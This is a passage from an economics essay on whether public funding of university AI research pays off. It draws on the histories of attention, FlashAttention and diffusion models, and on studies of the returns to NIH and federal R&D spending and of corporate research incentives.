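Early neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and generated the translation from that list, which worked badly for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, described a system that could refer back to the original words as it generated the translation, a method called attention. For each word of the translation, the system scores every original word and converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%.

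When the system is translating "the black cat" into French and is about to write "chat", it might give "cat" a score of 3, "black" 1 and "the" 0. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%. It then mixes the information about the three words in those proportions. The system learns the scores from examples of good translations, without being told which words correspond.

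"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate", the 2014 paper that introduced attention to machine translation, received support from CIFAR, the Canada Research Chairs programme, Canada's science and engineering research council and two public computing services. A company also supported Dzmitry Bahdanau, the first author. Training the best version took ten and a half days on a graphics processor, which most computer science departments could have managed. Two years later, Google was using attention in its translation service. Facebook researchers published a related idea within a few months of the paper, so the Canadian funding probably sped up the field by only about a year.

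In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. They replaced the part of the system that read a sentence one word at a time with attention, so a computer could process all the words at once during training. Google paid for the research, published it and let competitors use it. Advocates of public funding tend to argue that companies rarely do this kind of work, because a general method helps rivals as much as its inventor. These advocates can fairly reply that Google built on Montreal's work on attention. By the same standard, Google deserves some credit for the work universities have since done with transformers.

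The Montreal team had noticed that attention might be limited in its use elsewhere because it compares every word of the translation with every word of the original. This takes little computation for sentences of 15 to 40 words. In a transformer, a passage of 40 words needs 1,600 comparisons at each step, and one of 100,000 words needs 10 billion.

Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, made this much less of a problem in *FlashAttention* (2022). A graphics chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Standard software wrote the whole grid of comparisons into the slow memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the grid in small tiles that fit in the fast memory, so it never stores the whole grid. It still makes every comparison and gets the same answer. On eight Nvidia chips, the team trained a small language model in 2.7 days. Nvidia's own software took 4.7 days and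 a widely used alternative took 9.5. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of such methods, puts the usual gain for the attention step at two to three times.

The developers of PyTorch, the most widely used software for AI research, added FlashAttention in 2023. OpenAI reported using FlashAttention to train the open models it released in August 2025. University research can therefore reach frontier labs quickly when researchers give away a tool that companies already need.

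Credit for FlashAttention is hard to assign to any one funder. Dao's team thanked NIH, NSF, the Army's and Navy's research bodies, a Defense Department fellowship programme and about twenty companies. The NIH money came through a centre that studies human movement. If every funder claimed FlashAttention as a success, readers could easily count it several times.

Companies would probably have solved the problem soon anyway. The team started from Nvidia's code and discussed an attention algorithm with two Google researchers who had developed their own. But even a short head start can be valuable when companies spend billions on computing. If FlashAttention cut a company's computing costs by 5% one year earlier than a rival tool would have, it would save $250 million on the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and training computing in 2024. That must be far more than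 the project cost.

### Diffusion models

Image generators draw more on university research. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), a team at Stanford and Berkeley borrowed an idea from physics. They added noise to an image in small steps until only noise was left, and trained a neural network to reverse the steps. The network could then start from noise and produce a new image. The early results were pictures of tree bark, handwritten digits and overlapping circles. The US Navy helped fund two of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Surya Ganguli. Other support came from three private foundations and the education charity Khan Academy.

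Five years later, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used this approach at Berkeley to make high-quality images. The Navy again supported the work, as did an NSF fellowship, and Google lent the team chips. The method was still slow, because one image took hundreds of steps. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), by two OpenAI researchers, reduced this to about 50.

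Training was also expensive until Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues ran the process on compressed versions of the images (*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, 2021). Most of these researchers worked at German universities, and the German government and its research council supported them, partly through a project on the safety of self-driving cars. The startup Stability AI then paid for the computing to train Stable Diffusion, which it released in 2022. Several of the German researchers later founded Black Forest Labs, which sells image models.

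Diffusion took seven years to get from a first paper to a popular product, compared with 45 for reinforcement learning. Companies would have sold image generators without diffusion, and OpenAI's first one, DALL-E, did not use it. But the nearest substitute for the 2015 paper was an equivalent method that another Stanford group developed in a different way in 2019. The public might have lost little if the Navy had turned down the original team, but diffusion could have been delayed much longer if no government had paid for this kind of research.

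### Graphics chips and large-scale training

The video game market funded the hardware. Nvidia developed its graphics chips to draw detailed game scenes many times a second, and in 2006 it introduced CUDA, software that let people use the chips for other calculations. Investors disliked the expense, and the company's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008. Nvidia refused to give Hinton a free card when he asked for one, although he had been telling other researchers to buy them.

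CUDA drew on some university research. Ian Buck designed a language for general computing on graphics chips as a doctoral student at Stanford, in a group with Defense Department funding, and Nvidia later hired him to work on CUDA. But the chips would not have been powerful or cheap enough for Hinton's students if millions of people had not bought them for games.

Companies also paid for experiments with extremely large neural networks. OpenAI's researchers showed in 2020 that language models improve fairly predictably with more computing power and data, and then trained GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, released the year before. Many of these researchers had learned their field at universities, but universities could not have paid for this work.

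None of this refutes the third premise, that public research was one cause of commercial AI, but it does show that companies did more than sell what universities had invented. LeCun's check-reading system, Google's transformer and Nvidia's chips all came from corporate research, and two of them took years of spending before anyone could be sure they would be useful for AI.

### What success stories leave out

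Most accounts of how grants led to AI products come from people who gave or received the grants. They have good records but also an interest in the result. NSF's *Impacts from Investments* matches grants from as early as the 1950s to products such as chatbots and language-learning apps, but it doesn't mention any grants that came to nothing.

NSF also gives itself generous credit for the successes. It credits "NSF-funded researchers at Bell Labs" with teaching neural networks to read handwritten numbers, without identifying the grant or explaining that Bell Labs belonged to a company. NSF's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same claim without mentioning Bell Labs. NSF's *Reinforcement Learning* presents the pole on a cart as an example of NSF-supported research and leaves out the Air Force, which funded the group first. That account is incomplete, though NSF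 did support Barto for many years.

Barto makes a different mistake when he writes that reinforcement learning convincingly demonstrates that basic research drives technological progress, because one success can show only that it sometimes does. Judging how often requires looking at the failures too, and people rarely write articles about those. Governments have funded plenty of AI research that led to few products. Japan's trade ministry spent roughly $400 million in the 1980s and early 1990s on its Fifth Generation project, which built logical-reasoning computers that companies mostly ignored. American agencies spent decades funding AI systems based on hand-written rules, which contributed little to today's leading models.

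Working backwards from a product makes the problem worse. Governments pay for a large share of university research in every rich country, and every AI product uses hundreds of earlier ideas. Someone who traces those ideas back far enough is almost certain to find a public grant, whether or not the grant made any difference. A fairer test would be to follow every AI grant that an agency awarded in, say, 1985 and see what came of each. No one seems to have done this.

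The funding may have been worthwhile even though the histories omit the failures, because the returns from a few large successes can cover the cost of many failures. NSF says it has put more than $1 billion into computer vision since the late 1960s. Companies now use the technology in phones, factories and hospitals, so the whole programme could have been worth its cost even if it brought these uses forward by only a few months. Success stories also miss some benefits, such as students who learned to program on a failed project and later did useful work at a company. The histories are too selective to show whether the average grant was worth its cost.

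### Where public money made the most difference

| Work | Main public funders | Time to wide commercial use | Who else was close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | US Air Force, NSF | 45 years, to ChatGPT | Very few by 1977 |
| ImageNet | NSF, in part | 4 years, to Google's purchase of Hinton's company | Nobody with a public, hand-checked dataset of that size |
| Attention | Canadian agencies | 2 years, to Google's translation service | Facebook |
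| Diffusion models | US Navy, later NSF and Germany | 7 years, to Stable Diffusion | Another Stanford group |
| FlashAttention | NIH, NSF, US Army and Navy | About 1 year, to PyTorch | Google, Nvidia |

All five cases support the weak claim that publicly funded work came first. Support for the strong claim depends mainly on the last column. When the Air Force funded Barto, companies had mostly lost interest in reinforcement learning, so hardly anyone else was available to do the work. By the time Dao's team wrote FlashAttention, some of the world's richest companies were working on the same problem. Public money probably brought the work forward by years in Barto's case and by months in Dao's, though each month gained is worth far more now because so many people use the technology.

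The answer also depends on how much funding one imagines removing. Without a particular grant, another university would often have made the same discovery soon afterwards, as the Swiss laboratory and the second Stanford group suggest. This weakens the case for a small country to fund AI research, since the country could wait for someone else to publish. But it doesn't justify every government ending its funding, because the other university usually had public money too.

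Military agencies also funded this research more often than the debate about NSF would suggest. The Air Force or the Navy helped pay for work on reinforcement learning, backpropagation, diffusion models and FlashAttention. NSF contributed to most of the American cases, but often alongside other funders or after them. The United States could therefore protect NSF's budget and still lose some of the most important research if its armed forces stopped funding universities.

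This history supports funding neglected ideas more strongly than it supports funding AI in general. In 1977 nearly all of reinforcement learning was neglected, but companies now compete to hire people who work on it. To repeat the Air Force's success, an agency would have to back someone like Klopf, whose ideas neither companies nor most academics took seriously, and accept that most such ideas fail.

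## What extra public research money returns

The histories of reinforcement learning and ImageNet leave out the failures, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of return. Economists instead look for natural experiments, in which one field got more money than another for a reason unrelated to how promising its research was. If companies then invent more in the field that got more money, the money is the most likely cause.

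Such cases are rare because agencies try to fund the most promising research. If an agency spends more on gene therapy after a breakthrough, and companies then file more gene therapy patents, the breakthrough could explain both increases.

### Average and marginal returns

Suppose an agency receives 30 proposals that cost $1 million each, and it funds the 20 that reviewers like best. The top ten are worth $80 million to society and the next ten $20 million. The agency has spent $20 million to produce $100 million, an average return of $5 per dollar. But if the ten rejected proposals are worth only $7 million in total, spending another $10 million to fund them would leave society $3 million worse off. The marginal return, which is the return on additional spending, would be 70 cents per dollar.

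The case for a bigger budget depends on the marginal return, which is the return on the extra money. Famous successes are weak evidence of it, because the agency might have funded them on a smaller budget too. The marginal return is closer to the average return when reviewers are bad at predicting which projects will succeed, or when an agency has to reject a lot of good work. NSF rejects most of the research proposals it receives, so the ones that just miss are probably not much worse than the ones that just get in.

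### How luck at the cutoff shows what a grant does

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses the funding rules of NIH, the US medical research agency, as a near-experiment. Each application goes to a committee of scientists in one field, such as cell signalling, and to an institute responsible for one disease, such as cancer. The committee scores the application and ranks it against the others it has reviewed. The institute then has to fund applications in order of rank, whichever committee they came from, until its money runs out.

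Near that cutoff, luck matters a lot. Two equally good cancer applications with the same raw score can rank differently because one faced weaker competition in its committee. If that one ranks in the top 10% and the other only in the top 20%, and the cancer institute can afford only the top 15%, it will fund the first and reject the second.

Azoulay and colleagues added up the effect of luck in grant decisions for whole fields of research. In their illustration, each grant costs $2 million and two fields each have five applications close to the funding cutoff. If a coin toss decided each of these applications, half would be funded on average.

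| | Cell signalling in cancer | Tumour physiology |
|---|---|---|
| Applications near the cutoff | 5 | 5 |
| Expected funding | $5 million | $5 million |
| Grants actually made | 2 | 3 |
| Actual funding | $4 million | $6 million |
| Windfall | −$1 million | +$1 million |

Applications near the cutoff have the same average score in both fields, so tumour physiology's extra money doesn't reflect better proposals. If companies later file more patents related to tumour physiology than to cell signalling, and the same thing happens across thousands of such comparisons, the extra money probably caused the difference.

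The researchers used the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff and adjusted for differences in scores and ranks. They also checked that the windfalls were due to luck. If a windfall reflected excitement about a field, the field should have had more money than usual in the years before and after, but it did not. Among grants that narrowly won funding, the higher-ranked ones did not lead to noticeably more papers or patents.

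The study covered 153,076 grants made between 1980 and 2005. For each field, the researchers counted all company patents that built on similar science, including those that cited no NIH-funded work. This total would not have risen if NIH money had merely replaced company research.

Based on funding windfalls, an extra $10 million for a field led to an estimated 2.7 more company patents, though the data are consistent with anything from roughly zero to five. A simpler comparison that didn't use the windfalls gave 3.2 patents. Its margin of error was much smaller, but there was more risk that promising fields had attracted both the grants and the patents. More than half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

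Estimating the dollar value of patents takes more guesswork. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that $10 million led to 0.054 extra patents on approved drugs. Each drug has about eight patents and lifetime sales of about $3.47 billion, so if every patent contributes equally, the $10 million produces $23.4 million in sales, or $2.34 per dollar. The researchers were right not to give a rate of return, because companies have to pay for trials and manufacturing out of those sales, and patients may gain far more from a drug than its price.

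Still, this study is unusually useful for the critics' argument because it measures the marginal return. The grants near the cutoff are the ones an agency would add if its budget grew slightly, or cut if it shrank.

### Seventy years of American budgets

Studies of a single agency miss benefits that appear elsewhere in the economy, and one agency may not be typical. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy compares two attempts to avoid these problems, one using national data and the other using data on individual companies.

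Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) used national data in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They collected every appropriation for research and development at five federal agencies from 1947 to 2019, identified 257 large changes, and used budget documents, speeches and newspapers to work out why Congress had made each one. They dropped 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for NIH in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the rest were made for other reasons, such as beating the Soviet Union to the moon or curing cancer, so they are less likely to have coincided with some other cause of faster growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens also adjusted for earlier productivity growth and technology share prices, in case Congress had been reacting to promising inventions.

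The study then tracked business productivity, meaning how much companies produce from given amounts of labour and equipment. Productivity changed little for several years after an increase in civilian research money, then rose slowly. The gain became statistically clear between eight and 15 years after Congress voted the money.

The return is that gain divided by its cost. The government's stock of research knowledge, measured as past spending minus what has gone out of date, is worth about 6% of GDP, so adding 1% to it costs about 0.06% of GDP. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that this raises output by about 0.11% every year, after subtracting the effect of roads and schools that state and local governments built over the same period. Dividing 0.11 by 0.06 gives a return of about 180% a year. Their other estimates range from 140% to 210%, and their preferred one is 171%.

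A return of 171% a year sounds absurd, but it is easier to judge as a one-off sum. Knowledge goes out of date at about 16% a year on official figures, so the government has to keep spending to maintain it, and future gains are worth less than present ones. With a discount rate of 7%:

Value per dollar = yearly return ÷ (discount rate + rate of going out of date) = 1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16) ≈ $7.43

Using the same discount rate, the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the cost of laws, calculated $7.60 in 2025.

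This estimate's main weakness is its reliance on the space race. NASA accounts for the largest share of the extra money, and when Fieldhouse and Mertens left out the years around 1960, the result was only borderline significant. Leaving out NASA altogether gave a similar return of 160%, but with an uncertainty range of 62% to about 400%. The main estimate is also an average over seven decades, and they warn that future returns may differ. NSF grants make up a small part of the money they studied, although they cite other research in which patents funded by NIH and NSF had the largest spillovers.

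Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear long-run gain from defence research. But most of the extra defence money went to developing weapons and other products, much of it secret. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the value of military grants to universities, such as the Air Force and Navy grants that paid for early work on reinforcement learning and diffusion models. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) compared industries across rich countries and did find productivity gains from defence research.

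In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, Dyèvre (2024) followed individual American companies from 1950 to 2020 and used two sources of chance variation. First, wars, pandemics and the space race changed some agencies' budgets more than others, which affected companies differently depending on which agencies' research was closest to their technology. Second, the patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are more lenient, so chance partly decides which inventions become patents that other companies notice.

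Dyèvre found that a 1% fall in the public research available to a company slowed its productivity growth by 0.03% to 0.08%. He also found that companies benefited at least twice as much from public research as from one another's research. He attributes a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth to the decline in public research. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the share at between a fifth and a quarter.

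The size of Dyèvre's estimate isn't settled. His main figure in a January 2024 draft was 0.17%, at least twice the estimate he reported that June. He also relies on data from publicly listed companies, so he misses most startups, which matter a lot in AI.

Neither of these studies isolates university grants. Tania Babina and colleagues did so in a 2023 study that Fieldhouse and Mertens cite. They found that when federal grants fall, university researchers publish less and start fewer high-tech companies. Fornaro's *The impact of R&D policies* (2026) reviews about 20 years of research on public support for innovation, including subsidies and tax breaks for companies. It concludes that this support generally works, but that the estimates become less certain further along the path from spending to productivity.

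### What patent citations can and can't show

Advocates often prefer a simpler number, that nearly a third of American patents rely on federal research. It comes from a 2019 *Science* article by Fleming, Greene and colleagues, who examined every US patent granted to American inventors since 1926. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged federal support, or if it cited a patent or paper that did. By that measure, the share peaked at 30.0% in 2011 and was 28.2% in 2017. Venture-backed startups relied on federal research more than companies in general did.

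This is good evidence that companies use public research, but it doesn't measure the return on that research. The researchers say they didn't estimate how many of the patents would have existed without federal money. An inventor may also cite a paper for background, or because a lawyer suggested it.

In 2025, Azoulay and three co-authors used citations to study a larger cut. They identified the lowest-scoring 40% of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007, which a much smaller NIH would not have funded, and looked for links to drugs approved since 2000. The sample contained 557 drugs, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut*. Co-author Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* reports that only 14 of the drugs (2.5%) had patents that directly acknowledged one of these grants, but more than half had patents that cited at least one paper the grants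 had supported.

Those two results support very different conclusions. A drug's patents can cite many papers, so some link to a low-scoring grant is likely even if the grant made no difference. If low-scoring grants produced 40% of NIH's papers and a company cited three NIH papers at random, the chance that at least one came from such a grant would be 78%. The 14 direct links are stronger evidence. They suggest that reviewers' lower-ranked choices had some value, though not that all 14 drugs would have been lost without those grants.

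Citations are probably even less informative about AI. Sampat notes in *Taking Stock* that patents are a better guide to innovation in the life sciences than in other fields, which is one reason economists study medicine so much. AI companies keep many of their methods secret and give others away as free software. Counting patents would miss most of the value of FlashAttention, for example, because companies could just download it.

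### What the proposed cuts might cost

President Trump's 2025 proposals to cut research prompted several forecasts. IMPA's *Costs of Cutting Funding Scientific Research* (2025), by economists at American University, used a model of the whole economy to estimate that cutting public research spending by 25% would eventually make GDP 3.8% smaller than it would otherwise be. The Boston Globe's *Trump’s cuts to science funding could hurt US economy, study shows* compared the loss to the Great Recession, but noted that it would arrive over years and not go away.

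A 50% cut would cause a 7.6% loss, according to figures from the same model in *What's at Stake* (2025), a leaflet by The Science Coalition, which lobbies for research funding. That is exactly double the loss from the 25% cut, so the model appears to treat all research spending as equally valuable. If agencies cut their weakest projects first, the first 25% should do less damage than the next 25%.

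The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, modelled a 20% cut to federal R&D. ITIF's *Twenty Percent Cut to Federal R&D Would Cost the US Economy* (2025) puts the loss at $1 trillion over ten years. The cut would save the government $407 billion compared with holding spending flat, or $620 billion compared with increasing it in line with GDP. The largest estimated loss, almost $1.5 trillion in ITIF's *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025), assumes that American research spending would otherwise keep pace with China's, which Congress has not voted for.

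A loss of $1 trillion over a decade is about 0.3% of GDP, far less than IMPA's estimate of 3.8%. Timing probably explains much of the gap. If research takes eight to 15 years to raise productivity, a ten-year forecast leaves out most of the damage, while IMPA's figure is for the long run.

The modellers took the effect of research on productivity from earlier studies and calculated what followed. Their forecasts are therefore not new evidence that research pays, and they would be wrong if those studies were. Citing Fieldhouse and Mertens, IMPA and ITIF as three independent findings probably means counting some of the same evidence more than once.

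### Whether AI research returns more or less

Most of this evidence is about medicine, space or all of science together. The return on AI research could be higher. AI methods are useful in almost every industry, so they should spread even more widely than medical research, where most of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one being funded. A company can also adopt a better algorithm without building a factory or running a clinical trial, so the gains arrive sooner. At a discount rate of 7%, a gain after one year is worth more than two and a half times the same gain after 15 years. Some AI research, such as reinforcement learning, has still taken decades to pay off.

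The strongest reason to expect a lower return is that AI methods go out of date quickly. Suppose knowledge about AI loses 50% of its value each year instead of 16%. If its yearly return were still 171%, the value per dollar in the earlier calculation would fall from $7.43 to $3. That would still be a good investment, but with less room for error. Rapid obsolescence is also a reason to favour research on lasting questions, such as why models generalise, over improvements to this year's models.

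A second problem is that money can grow faster than the supply of researchers. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that extra research funding increased the number of new science and engineering doctorates, but only after seven or eight years. Until then, some of the extra money from a sudden rise in AI grants would go to higher pay for researchers already in the field, or draw them away from other good research. Companies may also be close to making some of the same discoveries, which would reduce what a grant adds.

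Productivity is also an incomplete measure of what AI research is worth. If a university team found a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and this prevented a disaster, the benefit might never appear in productivity figures, because the losses would not have happened. Harm from AI might also take years to appear in those figures. An average return for "AI research" would combine work that makes systems more powerful with work that makes them safer, and a government might reasonably value the two very differently.

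On this evidence, more money for American university AI research would probably return more than it cost, as the fourth premise claims. Even if knowledge about AI lost half its value each year, the spending would break even at a third of the yearly return that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate. The size of the return is much less certain, and the evidence doesn't support quoting $7 per dollar for an AI programme. The case is stronger for a steady increase than for the repeated doubling that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021, because the studies can't show how quickly returns would fall if an agency ran short of good proposals.

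### Whether one country should pay alone

Economists expect governments to spend too little on research because other countries get some of the benefit for free. Fleming and colleagues found that 12.4% of the US patents granted to foreign inventors in 2017 relied on American federal research, less than half the share for American inventors, so the country that paid for the research kept a clear advantage. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied Energy Department grants to small companies and estimated that 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States.

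Benefits that go abroad don't undermine the case for US funding, because the $7.43 counts only gains to American GDP. The United States also has most of the leading AI companies, so it is well placed to profit from new methods wherever researchers discover them.

The choice to fund research is harder for smaller countries, because an idea that makes companies 1% more productive is worth much less in a small economy than in a large one, but the research costs about the same. Canada's economy is roughly a thirteenth the size of America's. If a dollar of research raised productivity by the same percentage in Canada as in America, Canada would gain about 57 cents per dollar spent. Under the same assumption, the European Union would gain about $5.

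This crude calculation probably understates what Canada gets, because some benefits stay close to the university, such as graduates who take jobs nearby, startups that remain in the country and experts who can advise the government. Research spending in Toronto can have a large effect there, but much of the profit can still go abroad, as it did when Google adopted the Montreal team's work on attention.

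The calculation gives small countries a reason to share the cost, as EU members do through Horizon Europe, and to favour research whose benefits are likely to stay within their borders.

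## Whether companies would do this research themselves

In AI, unlike most fields economists have studied, some of the world's richest companies already compete to do the research. Azoulay and colleagues found that extra NIH money raised the total number of company patents, so it hadn't simply replaced private work in medicine. A grant for AI might simply replace private work, so the fifth premise, that companies will not do this research in a government's place, needs a separate test.

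### Why a company might turn down a good project

The standard argument for public funding comes from two economists who worked at RAND, a research organisation funded largely by the US Air Force. Richard Nelson published his version in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow gave a more general one in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

The economic case for public funding starts with the claim that companies struggle to keep the benefits of their research to themselves. In Arrow's example, a company runs elaborate tests and discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose benefits, and so does a rival who decides to examine similar metals. No patent system could make all of them pay. The company can't easily sell the knowledge either, because buyers don't know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no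 reason to pay.

The uses of new knowledge are also uncertain, and a company can't buy insurance against failed research, because being insured would weaken its incentive to succeed. Arrow thought that a large company could partly protect itself by running many small projects at once. Nelson wrote that basic research often turns out to be useful in an industry the company isn't in. He expected companies with many products to do most of it, since they had more chances to use a surprising result.

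A company therefore counts only the part of the value it expects to keep. If a project costs $4 million and would be worth $10 million to society but only $2 million to the company, the company turns it down because it would lose $2 million, even though society would gain $6 million. Arrow concluded that companies would spend too little on research, especially basic research, and that a government or another nonprofit body would have to pay for it.

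The argument holds even if companies do some research themselves. If the company in the example could keep $5 million of the value, it would go ahead, and a grant for the same project would add nothing. Arrow also admitted that his theory didn't determine how much a government should spend. He could only suggest judging by past returns, which is roughly what Fieldhouse and Mertens later tried to measure.

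### Why AI may be an exception

Frontier labs spend more on AI research than any government does. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) reports that in 2021 Google spent about as much on DeepMind alone as the US government allocated to academic AI research outside defence. Companies also do some fairly basic research. Google researchers invented the transformer, and two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins.

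AI companies do this research partly because they are so large. If a company spends several billion dollars on computing, a method that saves 1% can pay for the research behind it, even if every rival has the method a year later. AI companies can also run their models on their own servers and sell only the answers, so they can keep far more secret than Arrow's metal company could. Nelson later conceded in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* that companies and universities can sometimes patent the results of basic research.

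Knowledge may be easier to keep than the theory assumes, even without patents or secrecy. Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) gives the example of Thomas Keller, a chef who published his restaurant's recipes and stayed in business because most of the skill remained with his kitchen staff. But AI researchers often change employers and take what they know with them.

Companies have filled gaps left by universities before, as when American companies built up their own scientific laboratories between the world wars. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found that large companies near the technological frontier were likely to invest in science, especially in subjects where American universities lagged. This investment seems to have led to new kinds of patents and higher share prices.

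Many of those laboratories later shrank or closed, including Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun had developed his check-reading networks. A related study, *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the growing division of labour between universities and companies brought gains in some industries but left a gap in others. If a government cut its own AI research because companies were already funding such work, it would be relying on them to continue when their profits fell.

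Nelson and Arrow's theory still applies to AI, but companies can now profit from many more research projects than the two economists would have expected. The case for public funding depends on which projects companies still won't fund.

### What companies choose to study

Taufer and colleagues, writing for the Computing Research Association, claim that markets neglect ideas that are hard to sell. They list things that nobody yet understands about large AI models, such as why they generalise, how to train them on limited data, how to explain their decisions and how to protect them from attack. The list is weak evidence for the claim, since questions can stay open because they are hard, and AI companies work on all of these. They have commercial reasons to do so. Banks won't want a model that strangers can easily manipulate, and a company running short of training text has a strong incentive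 to find ways to train on less.

Their claim is more convincing for alternatives to today's models. A company that has put billions into one design usually gains more by improving it than by replacing it. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found in 2020 that companies' AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than universities' papers did, and more often dealt with methods that need a lot of data and computing. But investors do fund some alternatives. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on a different kind of model.

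Chesterman and Loy, of the National University of Singapore, give examples of research with fewer paying customers: rare diseases, adapting to climate change over several decades, and languages with little digital text. They accept that companies sometimes take on such work, but expect them to give priority to projects with a clearer source of income. Volunteers have done some of this work instead, including Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds language software for African languages. Most of these examples are research that uses AI, so they support public funding for using AI in other fields more than for research on AI itself.

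The most useful evidence is about safety research. A 2025 study by Strauss and colleagues examined about 1,200 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Chesterman and Loy report its finding that companies concentrate on work done before a model is released, such as testing it and aligning it (making it behave as its developers intend). Companies are less likely to support research on problems that appear once people are using the model, such as bias.

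The companies' choice makes commercial sense. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, while a study showing that the model treats some customers unfairly could reduce its developer's sales and lead to lawsuits. Such a study might be worth $10 million to society and still lose the company money. That makes the case for public funding stronger than the one Nelson and Arrow made, which was mostly about research that earns a company too little.

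The shortage of published company research on topics such as bias is a reason to fund those topics specifically. But companies may be right that alignment matters more than bias, since a very capable model that ignored its developers could do enormous harm. They may also study bias without publishing the results. And universities would need more than a grant to do the missing research, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models.

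### What companies publish

OpenAI described the size, design and training data of GPT-3 in 2020, but left all three out of its GPT-4 report in 2023, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Chesterman and Loy point out that even models that companies call open often come without the training data or the tests used to evaluate them.

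Companies still publish AI research. Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Publishing helps companies hire good researchers, who want to publish their work. The clearest change since then is that companies tend to withhold the results their rivals would most like to have.

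*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 scientific papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015, along with the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when their rivals used it. This may help explain why frontier labs, which use much of their own research and have close rivals, keep doing research but publish less of the valuable part.

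Some companies still publish their methods. Taufer and colleagues quote Chris Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, who said that the best way to learn about large language models was to read papers by Chinese companies. They present this as a warning that America is falling behind, but it also counts against their own argument, because DeepSeek, the startup Manning was discussing, is a business and still published its methods. However, DeepSeek could stop publishing whenever doing so no longer suited the company.

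Public money adds more value when companies would keep their own research secret. In the earlier example, a government spends $100 on research worth $300, and companies would have done 80% of it anyway. If the companies' version is just as useful, the public money adds only $60 of value. But if secrecy makes their version half as useful to society, they would have produced $120 of value instead of $240, and the public money adds $180. The one-half figure is only an assumption, but the example shows that a grant can be worth making even for research that a company is already doing.

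### When universities lose federal money

In 2004 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, cut its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason the government gave was that companies were paying for more university research. In their 2023 study *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues begin with this decision and then test what happens when researchers lose federal money.

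The researchers had records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including everyone the grants paid. They looked for narrow fields in which federal funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. These cuts often happened because an agency gave more to one programme and had less left for others. They compared about 1,300 people who had depended on the affected programmes with about 16,700 who had depended on programmes without such a cut. Startups and patents in the same fields did not fall across the wider economy at the same time, so the cuts probably didn't reflect a shortage of good ideas.

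| Outcome for researchers in the affected fields | Change |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | −14% |
| Private funding, all fields | +15%, but could be chance |
| Private funding, fields that already attracted it | +29%, weak evidence |
| Papers | About −15% |
| Basic research papers | −26% |
| Patents | Roughly doubled |
| High-tech startups | About −80% |

The last two changes start from a low base, because only about one researcher in 400 patented something or joined a brand-new high-tech company in a typical year.

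Private funders, which included charities as well as companies, replaced little of the lost money. They provided about 13% of the average researcher's funding, so a 15% increase in their contribution would equal only about 2% of the original budget. This implies that federal grants to universities crowd out very little private funding of the same researchers.

The new money also came with conditions. Companies usually want rights to what they pay for, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or start a business. Later inventors tended to cite the extra patents less. More than 40% of the company-owned patents belonged to a company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, suggests that free cloud computing could influence universities more subtly, by drawing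 them towards topics that suit the provider's platform, but does not measure how often this happens.

The study by Babina and colleagues has two limits that matter for AI. They counted papers in a biomedical database, which leaves out AI conferences. They also followed money that went to universities, so they would have missed a company that took up the abandoned research in its own laboratory, which is the most likely way for companies to replace public research in AI.

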